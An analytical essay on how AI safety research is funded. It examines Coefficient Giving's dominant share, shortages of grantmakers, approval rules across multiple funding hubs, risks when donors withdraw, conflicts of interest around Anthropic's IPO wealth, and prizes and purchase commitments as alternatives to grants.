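Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Coefficient before the team grew, agreed that it had too few grantmakers. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to plan something bigger and eventually gave them $1 million, and they founded Theorem. Anyone looking for projects ready to fund would have found only a small experiment. This suggests that grantmakers can create some of the projects they lack, if they can find people like Gross and Agrawal. Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

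Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) makes the case for hiring most strongly. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

A reader who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled about why anyone would need a scarce expert to direct funding. The reader could immediately name five established organisations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that could each make good use of another $10 million.

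Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation may lack money. It may want less of its income to come from Coefficient. Its extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or the organisation may be waiting for a review.

Only the last two are queues. If an organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient, a larger Coefficient won't help, and if its plans fall below Coefficient's standard, it needs a funder with a different standard. There is a shortage of grantmakers, but one hub can't solve all of it by hiring.

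### When one hub's taste becomes the field's

Coefficient supplied well over half of AI safety funding up to 2024, according to an estimate cited in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. By Manifund's figures, its share was about 72% in 2025 and will fall to about 54% in 2026 if all the funders carry out their plans. The two sources count different funders, so the 72% doesn't show that the share rose. Without the $250 million that Manifund infers for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%.

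Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes through Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion total that year, across all its causes.

A dominant funder shapes projects before it sees them, because founders design what they think it will like. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" That question is a warning sign, as is founders giving up after one refusal instead of trying elsewhere.

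Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF had funded some of this work in the meantime. In a comment on Mendel's post, a critic who had three calls with Coefficient's staff argued that most of its grantmakers lack the technical understanding to recognise work on the hardest parts of alignment. Outsiders could explain it, but most people who talk to a grantmaker want money, which makes their explanations hard to trust.

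Adding hubs would get more of the good projects funded, but also more of the bad ones. Suppose again that half of all projects are good, and that each hub approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The table shows what happens if three hubs judge independently.

| Approval needed | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One hub, with no others | 70% | 30% |
| Any one of three hubs | 97% | 66% |
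| Two of three hubs | 78% | 22% |
| All three hubs | 34% | 3% |

If any hub can fund a project alone, almost every good project gets funded, but so do two-thirds of the bad ones. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic hub decides. Giving every hub a veto has the opposite effect and stops two-thirds of the good projects.

The best rule depends on how much harm a bad project does, including the money it wastes. Letting any hub act is best if a bad project does less than about 0.4 times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring two approvals is best between 0.4 and 2.3 times, and a veto is best only above 2.3. A failed training course mostly wastes money, so one approval should be enough. Research that could help someone attack a power grid should need a second. Requiring two approvals for everything would double the work of people who are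 already overworked.

A panel can cause trouble even when people only mistakenly believe it has a veto. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants in 2026. According to Manifund, the panel had no power to decide, but the fund had earlier wrongly said that it could approve or veto grants. The head of the company that runs the rounds later acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended projects had not received their grants through the company.

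### When a hub or its donor withdraws

A donor's change of mind can quickly affect whole areas of work. In January 2025, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours listed categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can be sentient, and organisations connected with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong. He also listed many think tanks outside the United States, because they didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Coefficient's staff still recommended grants, but 80,000 Hours warns future grantmakers that a funder can override them even after a long relationship.

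Such a withdrawal need not be permanent. Moskovitz has since put money into Lightcone Commons, which belongs to the same organisation as LessWrong. But an organisation may run out of money before a funder returns. One that spends $1 million a year and has $500,000 in reserve can last seven and a half months after losing a funder that supplied 80% of its income, or fifteen months if the funder supplied 40%.

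The loss in 2022 was much more sudden. The FTX Future Fund had attracted people into AI safety with the promise of much more money, and some had left their jobs to start projects. When FTX collapsed in November, the money disappeared but many of the people stayed, so more applicants had to compete for the remaining funding. Nobody knows how many careers this disrupted. Losing Coefficient would be far worse because, as Lewars points out, FTX's foundation supplied only a fairly small part of the money for causes linked to effective altruism.

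A second hub protects against the loss of the first only if it normally has a lot of spare time. If two hubs can each decide 10 cases a month and each receives 6, applicants to either wait about a week on average for a decision. If one closes and its applicants move to the other, the remaining hub receives 12 cases a month and its backlog keeps growing.

The Long-Term Future Fund's closure in August was more orderly. It had about $3.7 million left, according to Manifund, and set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which also took over its open applications. The other $900,000 went to its successor. The fund's managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, so founders of such projects might have anticipated it.

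Any hub could plan for this by keeping enough money to pay a final grant to everyone who depends on it, and by agreeing in advance who would take over its applications. That money would sit unused, perhaps for years. A promise without a reserve ties up no money but is less reliable. For example, in October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

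A hub can also hand over work while it is still working well. In September, Coefficient passed its career grants programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. BlueDot is set up to make small, quick decisions and made more than 1,200 grants in the first ten months of 2026. But Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million, over a third of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised. The handover added a decision-maker but not an independent source of money, so the career grants would probably suffer if Coefficient's funding failed.

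### A broker's reason to keep people apart

The sociologist Ronald Burt used the term "structural hole" for a gap between two groups who don't know each other. A broker who knows both groups hears about opportunities first and can decide what each group learns about the other. This position is useful to everyone while the groups are strangers, but it becomes less valuable to the broker when they start talking directly.

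Suppose an intermediary introduces a founder to a funder and charges 5% of any grant that passes through it. The founder receives $1 million a year for three years. The intermediary earns $150,000 if every payment goes through it, but only $50,000 if the founder and funder deal directly after the first year. The extra $100,000 can influence even an honest intermediary, because it can easily find sensible reasons to stay involved. An intermediary that charges no fees has a similar temptation if its donors judge it by how many projects it is working with.

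There is little evidence that AI safety intermediaries do this, and Coefficient has done some of the opposite by sending donors to Longview and AISTOF, which advise donors independently of it. But Coefficient also knows a lot that others don't. Muehlhauser lists private information about grantees among the advantages of working there. One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons explained why each organisation was short of money. That would stop evaluators from mistaking a backlog for a negative judgment of the organisation.

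Confidentiality is a good reason for a hub to be careful about sharing why it refused an applicant, since founders tell one funder things they wouldn't want another to know. But the hub could ask each applicant for permission to pass on the reason. If it never asks, it may be protecting its own advantage over other funders more than the applicant's confidentiality.

A clearer warning sign is that a founder still can't write to the funder directly a year after the introduction. To prevent this, the intermediary can charge once for an introduction and nothing for later grants, or agree on a date when it will step back. Either would leave it with less money for helping founders later, for example when a leader resigns, so funders who want that help would have to pay for it separately.

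### The money expected from Anthropic

All these weaknesses will matter more if the expected money from AI companies arrives. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' promised 80% at $112 billion, according to KQED. The company closed its first day at about $1.76 trillion, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledges would be worth about $75 billion.

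*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The company's separate charitable fund can support nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes what the company's charitable commitments cost its investors. Much of this money could not have reached anyone by December, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. In July Manifund observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

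Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes, according to 80,000 Hours. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would be $1.85 billion, as much as all funders in the field expect to give in 2026. Distributing that much would take another 67 to 100 grantmakers at this year's average amount per grantmaker. At 1%, the total would be $370 million, which existing funders could probably distribute by hiring one or two dozen more grantmakers.

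Some people in the field worry that this money will favour work the company approves of. Employees who became rich by building advanced AI may like research that makes models safer and dislike campaigns to stop building them. If most donors share an employer, friends and advisers, their separate choices could leave the company's critics short of money without anyone giving an order.

Nolan describes more than 100 of those critics protesting outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The company replied that it remains true to its aim of competing on safety.

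Coxon's example also partly answers the worry, because people who have worked at Anthropic disagree about the company. There are thousands of possible donors, so even a small minority could support Anthropic's critics generously. Another reply is that company money for technical research would free other funders to pay for campaigns. This helps only if those funders want to, and Good Ventures' withdrawals show that a funder may have its own reasons to avoid politics.

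Some funders have tried to remove the conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so it has to raise its $100 million from a smaller pool of donors. To fund AI policy without a stake in the outcome, Coefficient now normally gives the shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, have moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they don't profit personally, but the nonprofit's future budget still depends on Anthropic's share price.

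The worry should be testable within a few years. If organisations that recommend legally binding limits on AI companies grow much more slowly than the rest of the field, and the growth elsewhere comes mainly from AI company staff, the critics were probably right. An organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models could already publish how much of its income comes from people who own the company's shares.

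### More funders, more hubs or one application

Coefficient itself has asked for more independent funders. It estimated in 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some were projects Good Ventures didn't want to fund. Others were organisations that wanted to get less than half of their income from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor let them accept about one more from Good Ventures.

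The first reason is stronger than the second. Good Ventures would presumably have spent the extra dollar on another safety project, so the new donor shouldn't claim all of its value. Coefficient also published the estimate without showing the calculation, while it was looking for donors to advise. Still, a European policy group gains something from a European funder that it can't get from a larger American grant.

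Lewars would go further and create several organisations as large as Coefficient. Lewars discloses running a donor advisory service that could benefit from this, and acknowledges that new funders would probably hire experienced people away from existing ones, make worse grants at first, and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. A new funder that hired 20 of the field's 67 to 100 grantmakers would take between a fifth and a third of them.

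Splitting a hub also makes decisions slower. If one hub can decide 20 cases a month and receives 19, a decision takes a month on average. If two hubs each have half the capacity and receive half the cases, a decision takes two months, because one hub may be idle while the other has a backlog. If worried founders apply to both, each hub receives 19 cases a month and can decide only 10. Founders would also lose their single meeting point and have to guess where to look.

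A shared application form can keep a common meeting point for applicants and funders while several funders make the decisions. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* describes applicants who answer the same questions on five slightly different forms. With one form, whichever evaluator was free first could take each application, so two small hubs could be as quick as one large one. But only one evaluator would then assess each project, and the field would lose the second opinion that was the reason for having two hubs.

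The form can also spread one evaluator's mistake, because a mistaken low rating will count against a founder with every funder who sees it. Hiding ratings until each evaluator has recorded a first opinion would reduce this risk, but evaluators would then spend time on projects that somebody else had ruled out for good reason. Because there are so few grantmakers, the most practical arrangement is probably one form, a handful of independent funders, and a second opinion only for projects that could do serious harm.

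### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder can sometimes offer a prize for a result and let anyone try, instead of relying on a grantmaker to choose a team in advance. In 2004 DARPA, an American defence research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. None finished, so DARPA kept the money and doubled the prize. In 2005 five vehicles completed a new course.

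In a prize competition, the teams take the risk that a grantmaker would otherwise have to judge. If a method for detecting tampering costs $3.2 million to develop and a team has a one in four chance of winning, the prize has to be at least $12.8 million for the team to expect to cover its costs. Four such teams would spend $12.8 million between them, mostly on work that doesn't win, though some of it may be useful. A founder without savings or investors can't enter, so prizes favour companies and rich universities.

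A prize works best when the result is easy to check. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which would look for security risks before new models are deployed. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and another $5 million depends on what other funders add. It is fairly easy to establish that an inspection took place, but harder to tell whether it was thorough, since a company might invite a friendly competitor for only a short visit. The fund will also consider grants for preparing inspections, which helps people who can't pay the costs in advance but means the fund has to do some of a grantmaker's work again.

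A purchase commitment rewards use as well as invention. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for supplying pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The manufacturers still had to develop the vaccines and find countries that wanted them.

A funder could do the same for the tampering method by promising its developer $400,000 for each of the first ten AI companies that ran an approved version for a year. The funder would pay $3.2 million if eight companies did, and nothing if none did. However, only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the funder might have to offer much more for each one. A company could also run the method just to help a friendly developer collect the money.

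Both arrangements also move work to the start, because someone has to specify in advance what counts as detecting tampering. A mistake in that specification could commit millions of dollars to a method that passes the test but misses real attacks. Writing the specification could take an expert months, so it would save time overall only if many teams entered or the funder could reuse the test.
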